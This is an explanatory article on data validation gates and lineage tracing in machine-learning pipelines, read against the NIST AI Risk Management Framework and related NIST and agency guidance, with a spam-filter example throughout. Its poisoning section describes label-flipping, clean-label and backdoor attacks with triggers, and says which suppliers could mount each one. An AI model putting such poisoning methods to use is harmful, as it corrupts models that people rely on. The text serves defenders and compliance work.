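# Data validation gates and lineage tracing in machine-learning pipelines under the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

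## What are data validation, provenance and lineage?

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from the examples in its training data, so an error in the examples can become an error in the model. Data validation and lineage tracing help developers control what data a model learns from. Data validation means checking data against stated expectations about its format, values and distribution. It is different from testing a finished model, and from the "validation set", which is data that developers hold back to tune a model during training. Lineage tracing means recording where data came from and what happened to it on the way to the trained model.

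The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the US Department of Commerce agency that works on measurement and technical standards. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* (AI RMF), released in January 2023, is voluntary guidance on managing the risks of AI systems.

Suppose a company runs an email service and retrains its spam classifier every week. A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, here "spam" and "not spam", and it learns from messages that already have one of these labels. Each week's training set contains 100,000 messages. The company takes 60,000 from its own mail system, where the labels come from customers' clicks on a "report spam" button. It buys 30,000 from a labelling vendor, a firm that pays people to read and label messages, and downloads 10,000 from a public forum where volunteers post mail they have received and label it as spam or not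 spam. People outside the company wrote most of these messages, including most of the 60,000 from its own mail system.

### From collection to retraining

Collection brings the three batches together. This is when it is easiest to refuse a file and to find out who supplied it, when, and who has held it since. The record of those facts is the data's provenance. Such records often contain little. Stokes, England and Kane (2021) observe in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* that training datasets circulate in many copies and rarely come with more than a hash on a website.

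A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file, and it changes if the file changes at all. The widely used SHA-256 function produces 64 hexadecimal characters however large the file is. If the vendor sends the hash of its 30,000 messages separately from the file, the company can compute the hash of the file it received and compare the two. A match is strong evidence that nobody altered the file after the vendor computed the hash, but it doesn't show that the labels were correct.

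Labelling attaches the answer that the model is meant to learn. In the spam example, three groups of people label messages, each with its own habits. A customer who clicks "report spam" on a newsletter she once signed up for applies a different standard from a paid reader with written instructions. A check at this stage might send a sample of the vendor's messages to a second reader and hold back the batch if the two readers disagree too often. It is useful to record who labelled each message and under which instructions.

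Most automatic checks run on the labelled data before anything else happens to it. Biessmann, Golebiowski and colleagues, in *Automated Data Validation in Machine Learning Systems*, list four things that such checks have traditionally examined. Correctness checks look for syntax errors, such as text in a column of numbers. Consistency checks look for duplicates and for values that have the right type but make no sense. Completeness checks count missing values, and statistical checks compute figures such as a column's average or most common value. The expectations are often written in a schema, a machine-readable statement of the fields, types, ranges and allowed values that the data should have. The spam company's schema might require every message to have a date, some text and one of the two permitted labels. A statistical check would also detect changes that no single row can reveal. If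 spam usually makes up half of the vendor's file but makes up nine tenths this week, someone should find out why.

Many of the defects these checks are meant to detect are accidental. Biessmann and colleagues cite a study that found Excel had introduced conversion errors in about a fifth of the papers in leading genomics journals.

A validation gate is a check that stops the pipeline or sends the data to a person for review when the data fails. Many checks do neither. Biessmann and colleagues mention an Amazon product, SageMaker Model Monitor, that raises an alarm when it detects a shift in the distribution of data at a deployed model, but the alarm alone doesn't stop the pipeline. Gates also burden the engineer who is on call when the pipeline halts. Biessmann and colleagues also describe a common workaround in which engineers declare a column of numbers to be plain text. Any value can pass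 as text, so the type check never fails again.

Cleaning then changes the data, typically by dropping rows, removing duplicates and outliers, rescaling numbers and filling in missing values. *Supporting Better Insights of Data Science Pipelines with Fine-Grained Provenance* (Chapman, Lauro and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with four customers, one of whom has no postcode. A standard repair fills the gap with the most frequent postcode in the column, 32768. That customer's postcode now looks like all the others, although nobody supplied it. Biessmann and colleagues point out that filled-in values of this kind often pass later checks for correctness and consistency. This is a good reason to put a gate before cleaning as well as after it.

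Lineage is the recorded chain of steps that leads from source data through each transformation to a trained model. For the invented postcode, it would include an entry naming the filling-in step and the values that step used. Chapman and colleagues keep such entries for individual values wherever they can. At the spam company, the same message might arrive from both the vendor and the forum with opposite labels, and a program might delete one copy as a duplicate. An engineer would then need a lineage record to find out which label survived. Writers use the two words loosely, and both Chapman and colleagues and Stokes and colleagues call the whole chain "provenance". It is useful to keep "provenance" for origin and custody and "lineage" for the chain of steps, because a company can have good records of one and poor records of the other.

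Training is the last stage at which a gate can keep a message out of the model. Afterwards, the company has to retrain without the message or try to remove its influence from the trained model. In the system that Stokes and colleagues propose, whoever trains the model checks the hashes of the datasets and training software before training, and writes a signed record for the model afterwards. A record like that links this week's classifier to the 100,000 messages it was trained on.

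Evaluation runs the new model on messages it did not train on and compares its answers with known labels. If accuracy falls, engineers may delay the release and return to the data. The test messages also need protection because an attacker may alter them. A more ordinary problem can arise if the company draws its test messages from the same three batches as its training messages. The same kind of false label can then appear in both sets, and the model will score well when it repeats the error.

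The release record should state which version of the model went live, on what date and with what test results. Retraining then starts the cycle again with new mail and new customer clicks, and attackers can exploit this loop. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks that NIST published, describes large-scale efforts to corrupt Gmail's spam filter, in which attackers sent millions of emails in the hope of changing what the filter learned. In another incident, someone submitted many similar samples of one ransomware family through a virus-sharing platform so that the VirusTotal threat intelligence service would misclassify that family. In both cases the attackers prepared their material after the model's first release and counted on later updates, so a gate that ran only before the first training would not have helped.

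### Form, origin and cause

If the newest classifier lets a fraudulent invoice into thousands of inboxes, the company will want to know whether the classifier's training data was well formed, where the data came from, and whether any of it caused the error. People often mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another.

Validation checks the form of data. Even if the company's logs show that all 100,000 messages had a date, some text and a permitted label, the data can still be bad, because "not spam" is a permitted label even on a message that is plainly spam. Biessmann and colleagues make the broader point that checks that ignore the model can both miss problems and raise false alarms. They can miss someone replacing letters with digits to get past a filter for adult language, and they can flag a shift in a column that the model has learned to disregard.

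Provenance and lineage cover where data and models come from. Stokes and colleagues describe the full record as a directed acyclic graph, a set of points joined by one-way arrows that never lead back to where they started. An engineer can follow the arrows forward from the forum to every model that used its messages, or backward from a model to all its sources. Weekly retraining fits this structure as long as each week's dataset and model each get their own entry.

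The same paper claims that the integrity of the system "is assured" once hashes have authenticated the datasets, the software and the model. That is too strong unless "integrity" means only that nobody has tampered with the files since their creators signed them. A file full of false labels will still pass these checks if its vendor signed it.

Lineage can narrow the search to the 100,000 messages used to train this week's model, but it doesn't show which of them caused a given output. Training data attribution estimates this and tries to rank the messages. One attribution technique, the influence function, is a statistical method for finding the training samples that mattered most to a prediction. Attackers can use it too. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers have used influence functions to design harmful training samples.

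### Data poisoning

Data poisoning is the deliberate addition or alteration of training data to change how the trained model behaves. Its timing distinguishes it from evasion. A spammer who writes "fr33 m0ney" to get past the current filter is evading it, while a spammer who sends mail in order to change next week's filter is poisoning it. (One message can do both.)

Vassilev and colleagues classify poisoning attacks by the attacker's goal, which may be to degrade the model generally, cause errors on a few chosen inputs, or plant a backdoor. Attacks also differ in whether the attacker controls the labels. In label flipping, the attacker attaches false labels to examples. In a clean-label attack, the attacker has no control over the labels, which may all be correct, and instead does harm through the content of the examples.

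General degradation, which the taxonomy calls availability poisoning, makes the model worse overall until people stop using it. With false labels, a forum member could do this simply by posting thousands of receipts and newsletters marked as spam. The attacker needs no knowledge of the model but may need to supply a large share of the training data, and the forum provides only a tenth of the company's. A cleverer version uses correct labels. In an early attack that Vassilev and colleagues describe, Nelson and colleagues created spam containing long runs of words from legitimate email. Every message was correctly labeled as spam, but a filter trained on them comes to treat ordinary words as signs of spam and starts to block legitimate email.

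Targeted poisoning changes the model's answer on only a small number of inputs. An employee at the labelling vendor who wants one firm's newsletter to land in the spam folder could add several past issues marked as spam. A fraudster who doesn't control the labels could prepare for a fake invoice from an invented haulage company by first posting harmless delivery notices from that company on the forum. Readers would correctly mark the notices "not spam", which could make the model more likely to accept an invoice with the same name and phrasing. This second example is more an illustration than a documented threat, because researchers have tried nearly all the clean-label targeted attacks in the taxonomy on images only.

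A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The first such attack, BadNets, dates from 2017. Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and changed the labels of those images to a class they chose, after which the model assigned other images with the patch to that class. For email, the trigger could be an odd reference number at the foot of the message. The attacker supplies spam that contains the number and is falsely labelled "not spam", and later adds the number to any spam that has to get through. In a clean-label backdoor, the attacker instead supplies harmless messages that contain the number and are correctly labelled "not spam", and the classifier learns the association. Clean-label backdoors typically need more samples, according to Vassilev and colleagues. The trigger also has to be rare in normal use,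 or the model's odd behaviour would appear in everyday traffic and raise suspicion.

The attacks available to a person depend on which part of the pipeline they can reach. The vendor's staff can set labels on 30,000 messages. A forum member can write both a message and its label, but only within the batch of 10,000. An ordinary spammer can reach the largest batch, the 60,000, by sending mail to the company's customers. The customers decide on the labels, so unless the spammer also controls some customer accounts, only clean-label attacks are available. Vassilev and colleagues consider this situation realistic and compare it to malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a threat intelligence platform and antivirus signatures or some other outside method then supplies the label. They also say that poisoning is difficult to mount in the real world because it requires some control over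 the training process. A company that collects new mail from strangers every week gives them a little of that control each time it retrains.

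## What does the NIST AI RMF say about training data?

The AI RMF gives a company like the email service reasons to track where its messages came from, and several prompts to think about data from outside suppliers. It doesn't tell the company to check each week's batch or to stop training when a check fails. Summaries of the framework can make it sound firmer than it is.

### How the framework is organised

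In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed NIST to write the framework. NIST held three workshops and took public comments on a concept paper and two drafts. The resulting *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is about forty pages long and is for any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI. NIST wanted it to be voluntary, "outcome-focused and non-prescriptive", so it describes results and leaves the choice of methods to the organisation.

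In Part 1, NIST explains how to think about risk and sets out seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, such as being "secure and resilient" or "accountable and transparent". Part 2 contains the Core, a list of outcomes grouped under four functions. Govern covers an organisation's policies, responsibilities and culture. Map covers what a system is for, what it consists of and whom it might harm. Measure covers testing and monitoring, and Manage covers decisions about which risks to deal with and how.

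The functions are divided into 19 categories, which are divided into 72 subcategories, each with a code. MAP 4.1, for example, is the first subcategory in the fourth category of Map. Each subcategory describes an outcome that an organisation can aim for. Under MAP 1.5, the organisation has decided and written down its risk tolerance, or how much risk it will bear to reach its objectives. NIST doesn't say how much that should be. An organisation may adopt all 72 subcategories or only some, and the actions in the Core "do not constitute a checklist".

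NIST also publishes the AI RMF Playbook, a separate online companion that suggests actions for achieving each outcome. *AI RMF Core* (2023), the online edition of Part 2's main chapter, describes the Playbook as also voluntary and lets organisations choose the suggestions that suit them. Both the outcomes and the suggested actions are therefore optional.

### Poisoning and provenance

In section 3.3, on security and resilience, NIST lists data poisoning as a common security concern, along with adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool a trained model) and the theft of models or training data. The section does not define poisoning or give advice specific to it. NIST refers readers to its Cybersecurity Framework and its Risk Management Framework, which give general guidance on protecting information systems. Despite the similar name, the Risk Management Framework is a separate document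 from the AI RMF.

That older guidance may be of limited help, because NIST writes in Appendix B that guidance from before the AI RMF could not comprehensively address attacks on machine learning or the risks of third-party AI technology. Section 3.3 identifies data poisoning as a problem but gives no remedy, so a company that filters spam would have to look for one elsewhere.

In Section 3.3, NIST also writes that resilience "goes beyond the provenance of the data" to include unexpected or hostile use of the model or data. A company can therefore know exactly which vendor sent it a file and still be unprepared for an attack on the finished classifier.

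The sentence in the AI RMF that people most often connect with data records is in section 3.4, on accountability and transparency. NIST writes there that maintaining the provenance of training data, and supporting the attribution of a system's decisions to subsets of that data, "can assist with both transparency and accountability". This is weaker wording than in the next sentence, where NIST writes that training data "should" follow intellectual property law.

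NIST names transparency and accountability as the benefits of provenance. It doesn't present provenance as a defence against poisoning, although a company might reasonably use it as part of one. If a fraudulent invoice gets through the spam filter, a provenance record could help the company explain to customers which suppliers' messages it had trained on. Section 3.4 doesn't address whether the same record could have stopped a poisoned message.

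NIST also doesn't specify what a provenance record should contain, how long to keep it or who should be able to see it. Attribution to "subsets" of training data could mean tracing an error to the vendor's 30,000 messages as a group, or to a dozen messages within them. Tracing it to the group might only require comparing models trained with and without the vendor's file, while tracing it to a dozen messages is the much harder problem of training data attribution. NIST doesn't name a technique for either, and it adds that transparency measures should take into account their cost and the need to protect proprietary information.

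Section 3.4 describes transparency fairly broadly, from design decisions and training data through model training to who made each deployment decision and when. A company that recorded all of this would have much of a lineage record, but the record might still omit small transformations in between, such as the deletion of a duplicate message.

### Two meanings of "validation"

The AI RMF uses the word "validation" often, but usually in a different sense from data validation. In section 3.1, NIST takes its definition from ISO 9000:2015, an international standard for quality management vocabulary. Under this definition, validation means confirming, with objective evidence, that something meets the requirements for a specific intended use.

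The spam company's schema can confirm only that the vendor's messages are well formed. To validate the classifier in the ISO sense, the company would first have to state what the classifier must do, such as deliver at least 999 of every 1,000 legitimate emails, and then run tests to show that it does. A classifier could fail those tests even if all its training messages were well formed, or pass them even if a few hundred had no date.

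The subcategories follow the wider sense. Under MEASURE 2.5, for instance, organisations demonstrate that the system to be deployed is valid and reliable. This outcome applies to the whole system, and a company could pursue it without validating a single batch of data.

Appendix A addresses data more directly. NIST writes that test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) work on design, planning and data may centre on the assumptions behind a system's design, data collection and measurements. The spam company, for example, assumes that mail from the public forum resembles the mail its customers receive. A schema can't test that assumption, so the appendix covers something an ordinary data check would miss. But the company could test the assumption once, when it designed the system, and never check another week's batch.

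Appendix A includes gathering and cleaning data, and documenting a dataset's characteristics, among the tasks of people who design AI systems. Appendix B warns that data may not represent the setting where the system will operate, may become stale, or may have no available "ground truth" (a correct answer to compare with). It also warns that intentional or unintentional changes during training may fundamentally alter a system's performance, which would cover poisoning. NIST lists these risks to explain how AI differs from ordinary software and attaches no particular checks to them.

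### The subcategories that bear on data

The word "data" appears in only five of the AI RMF's 72 subcategories, and the phrase "training data" appears in none. MAP 2.3, MAP 4.1 and GOVERN 6.2 mention the data that goes into a system. In MAP 5.1 and MEASURE 4.3, the word refers to evidence about a system's effects or performance. Several other subcategories are indirectly relevant to training data.

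MAP 2.3 is the most useful subcategory for thinking about data before training. Organisations following it identify and document the considerations behind their scientific methods and testing, including how they collect and select data. NIST's examples are availability, representativeness and suitability. The spam company might record why it takes a tenth of its messages from a forum whose members are probably more interested in spam than most people. MAP 2.3 also mentions construct validation, which means checking that a measurement captures what it is meant to. The company would have to check how well a click on "report spam" identifies spam. MAP 2.3 does not call for a new check on every batch.

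The framework covers outside suppliers in more detail. MAP 4.1 calls for an organisation to have, follow and document a way to map the technological and legal risks of its system's components, including third-party data. The only harm it names explicitly is a legal one, the infringement of intellectual property and other rights. For the forum's messages, the company should consider legal questions, such as whether volunteers had any right to post mail that other people wrote, and technological ones, such as whether one volunteer could post thousands of messages with false labels.

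A validation gate fits most naturally under MAP 4.2, which has the organisation identify and document its internal risk controls for the system's components. A gate on the vendor's file would be one such control. If the company already has a gate, MAP 4.2 is a reason to write down what it checks and who may override it. If the company has none, documenting its controls would expose the gap, but MAP 4.2 doesn't specify how to fill it.

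Under GOVERN 6.1, an organisation should have organisation-wide policies on AI risks from third parties, including infringement of their rights. GOVERN 6.2 adds contingency processes for failures or incidents in third-party data or AI systems that the organisation considers high-risk. Suppose the labelling vendor admits in March that an employee falsified labels throughout January. The spam company would need to know which weekly classifiers had used the vendor's January files, and whether it still had an older classifier it could restore. With a lineage record, it could quickly identify the affected classifiers. GOVERN 6.2 doesn't mention such a record, but a contingency plan for bad data would be hard to carry out without one.

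MANAGE 3.1 provides the best support in the Core for repeated checks on data. Under this outcome, the organisation regularly monitors the risks and benefits of third-party resources, and applies and documents risk controls. Data from a vendor is a third-party resource, and "regularly" suggests more than a single review when the contract begins. A weekly gate or a quarterly audit of the vendor would each be a sensible way to meet this outcome, though the audit would let twelve or thirteen weekly batches through before anyone looked.

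These third-party subcategories leave a gap for the spam company. In Appendix A, NIST describes third parties as outside providers, developers, vendors and evaluators of data, models and related services. The labelling vendor fits this description, and the forum probably does. The 60,000 messages from the company's own mail system don't fit it well, even though any spammer can add to them. A company that relied on only these subcategories could put strict controls on its smaller sources and none on the one attackers can reach most easily.

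Security testing could close the gap. Under MEASURE 2.7, the organisation evaluates and documents the system's security and resilience "as identified in the MAP function". Since section 3.3 lists data poisoning under security, a thorough evaluation would include it, whatever the data's source. But the evaluation depends on the earlier mapping. If the people who mapped the system's risks never thought of spammers as contributors to the training data, the people who measure its security may not test for them. MEASURE 1.1 also lets an organisation leave a risk unmeasured if it documents the omission.

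Under MEASURE 2.8, the organisation examines and documents the risks associated with transparency and accountability, as it does for security under MEASURE 2.7. Together with section 3.4, this is the closest the Core comes to addressing provenance. An assessor could reasonably record as a risk that the spam company can't identify who labelled a third of its messages. The word "provenance" doesn't appear in any subcategory, so an organisation that worked only from the Core's tables would not see it.

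### Does the framework recommend gates and lineage tracing?

Neither "gate" nor "lineage" appears in the framework's main text, subcategory tables or appendices. Traceability comes up once, in the chapter on Measure, where NIST writes that measurement gives managers a "traceable basis" for decisions about tradeoffs. The phrase refers to justifying a decision, not to tracing a message from the forum into a model.

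Commercial summaries can turn these permissive passages into duties. Salt Security's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, a security vendor's guide, tells organisations that they "must ensure traceability of AI decisions". The AI RMF's own passage on the same characteristic says that attribution to training data can assist. The framework is voluntary, and that sentence isn't phrased as advice that everyone should follow, but a compliance officer who had read only the vendor's guide might think that a company without lineage records was violating the framework.

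A supporter of the stronger reading could reply that a word search is too literal. NIST deliberately describes outcomes rather than tools, so the absence of the word "gate" shows little about what NIST wants. It is also hard to imagine how a company could apply risk controls to a vendor's data, as described in MANAGE 3.1, without ever checking it.

Validation gates and lineage records are good ways to pursue several of the AI RMF's outcomes, but the framework doesn't require or specifically recommend them. MANAGE 1.3 lists four possible responses to a high-priority risk: mitigating, transferring, avoiding or accepting it. The spam company could mitigate the risk from the forum with a validation gate, avoid it by dropping the forum, or accept it and record the reasons. It could also transfer part of the vendor risk through a contract that makes the vendor pay for bad labels. All of these responses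 are consistent with the AI RMF, and only the first involves a gate.

### Go/no-go decisions

The framework describes when an organisation should decide whether to proceed with an AI system. By the end of the Map function, the organisation should know enough to make a first "go/no-go" decision on whether to build or use the system. Under MANAGE 1.1, it determines whether the system achieves its intended purposes and whether development or deployment should proceed. If a system presents unacceptable risks, such as severe harm that is already happening, NIST writes that development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage the risks.

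These passages describe a go/no-go decision about an entire system, not a validation gate, though both involve a test and a possible halt. The spam company's managers would ask whether to run an automatic filter at all, given that it will sometimes hide a legitimate email from a hospital or a bank. They would weigh its benefits against its risks, and if they decided against it, customers would get no filter or a different one.

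A validation gate accepts or rejects one batch of data. It might check this week's 30,000 vendor messages against a schema and a few statistical limits in minutes, without a manager's involvement. If the batch fails, last week's classifier can keep running while someone investigates. A company that makes an excellent go/no-go decision in January could still train on a poisoned batch in June.

Weekly retraining narrows the difference somewhat. If the company treats each new classifier as a new deployment, it makes the MANAGE 1.1 decision every week. Even so, the people deciding would be judging a classifier that had already learned from the batch. They would notice damage that showed up in their tests, such as a sudden rise in blocked newsletters, but probably not a backdoor whose trigger was missing from the test messages.

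### Suggestions in the Playbook

The Playbook goes into more detail. For each subcategory, it offers background, suggested actions, questions for an organisation to answer in its documentation, and references. Its suggestions cover data quality, audit logs, provenance and third-party data, all of which matter when building gates or lineage records.

Suggestions like these in NIST's *Map*, the Playbook's page on the Map function, could lead to a rule about data. Under MAP 1.5, NIST suggests that organisations identify the maximum risk they will tolerate, above which they won't deploy a system or will take it out of service early. It also suggests that they establish tolerance levels and give each one a suitable amount of oversight. Suppose the spam company decides it can tolerate losing one legitimate email in 1,000. Its engineers could then work out how many false labels in the training data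 would push losses above that limit, and set a gate to hold any batch whose sampled error rate is too high. The calculation and the gate would be the company's own additions to NIST's suggestion that it set a tolerance.

In the Playbook, NIST also writes that an organisation may consider a "no-go" decision if mapping a system's risks is prohibitively difficult. This could matter when nobody knows where data came from. If the forum kept no record of who posted or labelled its messages, the company couldn't say how likely a coordinated attack was. NIST's suggestion concerns the whole system, but the company could leave out the forum's batch for the same reason.

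NIST also suggests that go/no-go decisions can take account of feedback from interested parties but should stay independent of those parties' financial and reputational interests. Data validation gates can involve a similar conflict of interest, because an engineer with a deadline to ship a classifier has a motive to loosen a failing check. Giving someone else the power to change the gate's limits would apply NIST's principle on a smaller scale.

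The page's references for MAP 1.1 include *Datasheets for Datasets*, in which Timnit Gebru and colleagues propose standard documents to accompany datasets, and a guide to writing "data statements" for language data. These two works give more detail than the AI RMF itself on what a provenance record might look like.

### The Generative AI Profile

A profile applies the AI RMF to one setting, technology or sector. NIST released the *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (NIST AI 600-1) on 26 July 2024. It covers systems that produce text, images and other content, and proposes actions for managing the risks specific to them. NIST has also published more technical companion documents, including SP 800-218A on secure software development for AI.

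The Profile is more explicit about data than the Core. Its suggested actions include policies for documenting the origin and history of training data, and tests of how data flows through a system from its original sources. Origin and history are roughly what provenance and lineage records contain. The suggestions are voluntary, and documenting the history of data doesn't by itself stop bad data from reaching a model.

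The Profile uses "provenance" for the origin of a model's output as well as its training data, which can mislead readers. The provenance of output includes, for example, whether a photograph came from a camera or an image generator. Developers try to record this by attaching signed information to a file or hiding a watermark in it that software can detect later. These methods help people who receive the content, but they don't reveal what the generator was trained on.

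Suppose a customer of the email service receives a letter from a bank, and a watermark shows that a language model wrote it. The watermark gives provenance for the letter, but it doesn't show which documents the model trained on or whether any of them contained a backdoor. If the letter later enters the spam company's training set, the watermark would also help the company record that a machine wrote it. Someone who reads that an AI developer "supports provenance" should find out whether the developer means provenance for model outputs or for training data.

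### The revision of version 1.0

NIST calls the AI RMF a living document and plans a formal review with input from the AI community no later than 2028, but a revision has already begun. According to a notice above the online edition of NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the White House's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 gave NIST, among other tasks, that of removing the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

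Those changes would affect parts of the Core such as GOVERN 3, which covers workforce diversity. The passages on data poisoning, provenance and third-party data don't deal with any of the three topics, so the ordered deletions wouldn't change them. NIST may change more than the plan requires.

In June 2026, NIST stated on the framework's main page that version 1.0 "is being revised", and in August it still described a new version as in progress. NIST will update the Playbook only after the framework. It doesn't appear to have published a draft of the new version by early November 2026, so version 1.0 remains the text to use.

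A revised edition of the AI Risk Management Framework could well appear under a different name, so a search for it may need more than the old title. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, a report from a news site on the federal government, an executive order requires agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in official communications and non-statutory documents. NIST has renamed its AI topic page accordingly, but the page, *Super intelligence* (2017), last modified on 30 September 2026, still lists the framework under its original name.

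NIST (2026) has already switched terms in a related document, a draft report on adversarial machine learning released on 9 November, which uses "SI systems" throughout. The report covers the same subject as the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues and focuses on agentic systems, which can carry out tasks by taking actions of their own. The public can comment on the draft until 18 December 2026. The report is a guide to attacks and defences, separate from the AI RMF, and its release doesn't change any of the framework's outcomes.

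## Which documents turn the framework into specific checks?

Under MANAGE 3.1 of the AI RMF, the spam company should regularly monitor its vendor's data and apply risk controls. An engineer can't turn that into code without knowing which files to check, when to check them, what to look for, and what to do with a file that fails. Several documents with more technical detail answer some of these questions, and most of them are voluntary, like the framework.

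### SP 800-218A and practice PW.3

NIST's most specific instructions on training data are in a guide to writing secure software, *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (SP 800-218A; Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024). The guide extends NIST's general list of practices for software makers to cover AI models. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 called for it, and NIST published the final version before President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

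The guide by Booth and colleagues breaks each practice into tasks and gives each task a high, medium or low priority. Many tasks come with recommendations, which an organisation should follow, or considerations, which it should think about following. Many also list related AI RMF outcomes. For example, the task of checking data for poisoning lists MANAGE 1.3, on responding to high-priority risks, so an engineer can start from that outcome and find a specific task to carry out.

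Practice PW.3, "Confirm the Integrity of Training, Testing, Fine-Tuning, and Aligning Data Before Use", aims to keep data that would probably harm a model's security out of training and testing. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a narrower set of data, and aligning data teaches a model to behave as its developers intend. The general list for software makers has no equivalent of PW.3.

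Under task PW.3.1, which has high priority, developers analyse data for signs of poisoning, bias, homogeneity and tampering before they use it, and mitigate the risks "as necessary". They should verify the data's integrity, and its provenance when they know it. Booth and colleagues suggest methods such as anomaly detection, filtering and fact-checking, and advise developers to consider human review. The spam company could check the vendor's file against the hash the vendor sent, search the forum's batch for clusters of nearly identical posts, and ask someone to read the few hundred strangest messages.

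Under Task PW.3.2, which has medium priority, developers track the provenance of all their data when they know it and document which data has no known provenance. The spam company might know which paid reader labelled each of the vendor's 30,000 messages but have only usernames for the forum's 10,000. Recording that gap is useful because it shows where an investigation would have little information.

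Under PW.3.3, developers prepare the model for attacks by including adversarial samples in the training and testing data, such as messages that spell "free money" with digits and are correctly labeled "spam". This complicates the other checks because some of the data is now meant to look hostile. Unless the company marks these messages, its anomaly detector may discard them.

Other parts of the guide support PW.3. Under PW.4.4, developers verify the integrity, provenance and security of any dataset they acquire from outside before using it. Under PS.1.2, they protect stored data from unauthorised changes and continuously monitor its integrity, which would matter if someone altered the vendor's file between delivery on Monday and training on Thursday. Under PW.8.2, they retest a model whenever they retrain it or add a new source of data, so the spam company would have to retest its model every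 week.

The guide also covers much of what goes into a lineage record. Booth and colleagues recommend tracking the versions of the tools that collect, clean and transform data, and documenting the whole training process. They admit that this has limits. Developers can manage a model's source code with ordinary version control, but its final weights (the numbers it learns) exist only after training, and it is hard to track everything that shaped them. Developers should therefore document what their records leave out.

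### How close is PW.3 to a validation gate?

PW.3 is probably the closest thing to a validation gate in NIST's finished guidance. Its checks happen before training and are meant to keep harmful data out. The AI RMF's outcomes on third-party data have neither feature, and a company could meet them with a quarterly audit.

However, PW.3 doesn't specify what counts as failure or what has to happen next. Suppose the anomaly detector flags 400 of the forum's messages. The phrase "as necessary" allows the company to delete all 400, delete the worst 50, or decide that the risk is small and train on everything.

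A company can fill the gap with another task in the same guide. Under PO.4.1, developers define criteria for their security checks and consider requiring a person's approval when a risk passes a threshold. The spam company could hold the vendor's file whenever a second reader disagrees with more than 2% of a sample of labels, and let only a named manager release it. That would be a validation gate, but the company would be choosing the 2% threshold and the manager, since the guide doesn't specify them.

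NIST deliberately left these choices open. Booth and colleagues describe the guide as a starting point and "not a checklist", and expect organisations to weigh cost and feasibility when deciding which tasks to adopt. A fixed limit would also be hard to defend, since a 2% error rate might be excellent for spam labels but far too high for X-ray labels.

NIST also limited the guide's scope to generative AI and "dual-use foundation models", which are broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters. A spam classifier is usually far smaller and falls outside that scope. But PW.3 doesn't depend on a model's size, so a company with a small classifier can use it unchanged.

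### The Cyber AI Profile and the control overlays

NIST has two other projects that could lead to more specific checks. One is the draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), which NIST published as IR 8596 on 16 December 2025. It applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a widely used set of security outcomes, to three areas: securing AI system components, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. Training data belongs mainly to the first area.

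The core of the draft is a set of tables covering the Cybersecurity Framework's subcategories. For each subcategory, NIST adds AI-specific considerations and proposes a priority from 1 to 3, according to *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*, an article on the legal news site Mondaq. Some subcategories already concern data, such as those on keeping inventories of data and its metadata and protecting the integrity of stored data. For the spam company, this would mean listing every weekly batch and being able to detect a change to any of them. Neither measure would reveal that the vendor's labels were false when they arrived, so the AI-specific considerations matter more here than the original subcategories.

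NIST took comments on the December draft until 30 January 2026 and planned to publish an initial public draft next. In March 2026, the December draft was still the only version NIST listed, so companies should treat its priorities as provisional.

The other project is Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, or COSAiS. NIST publishes a large catalogue of security and privacy controls, SP 800-53, which US federal agencies have to use for most of their information systems. An overlay adapts controls from the catalogue to a particular kind of system. In a 2025 concept paper, NIST proposed overlays for several uses of AI, including fine-tuning predictive models, and a spam classifier is a predictive model.

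The catalogue already has controls that would suit training data. Under SR-4, an organisation documents and maintains the provenance of systems, components and associated data. SI-7 covers tools that detect unauthorised changes to information, and SI-10 covers checks that inputs are valid. An overlay could explain how to apply each control to a training set. Such an overlay could matter more to government agencies than the AI RMF does, because they already have to select controls from the catalogue and show assessors that the controls work.

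The overlays were still in development in January 2026, when NIST planned to give an update on them at a workshop on the Cyber AI Profile. Until NIST finishes them, neither project gives engineers a final data check that isn't already in SP 800-218A or the older catalogue.

### When to discard data or abort training

Security agencies give the clearest instructions to stop. In May 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly issued *AI Data Security*. The guidance is mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, including defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure, and is organised around the AI RMF's six stages of an AI system's life.

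The agencies recommend checksums and cryptographic hashes to detect changes to data in storage or in transit. A checksum is a short value computed from a file, and simple versions catch accidental damage but not skilled forgery. The agencies also recommend digital signatures, which let a recipient confirm who approved a file and that nobody has changed it since. Someone signs the original dataset, and whoever revises it signs the revision.

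These signatures go with a provenance database kept as an append-only ledger, which means people can add entries but can't change old ones. If an engineer at the spam company removed 300 duplicates from the vendor's file, she would store the shorter file as a new entry, describe the change and sign it. The original would remain available for comparison.

Two of the agencies' rules are full validation gates, each with a test and a consequence for failing it, and both would be easy to program. Anyone who downloads data with a published hash should discard the data if its hash doesn't match. When a training run opens the database, the system should verify the database's certificate. If that check fails, the organisation should abort the training and audit the whole database for changes.

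Both rules detect tampering but don't test whether the original data was good. The agencies' advice on content is looser. They say organisations should verify "as much as possible" that a dataset is free of malicious or inaccurate material before taking it in, and should run anomaly detection and clean the data before every training run. They don't set a threshold for how many anomalies are acceptable.

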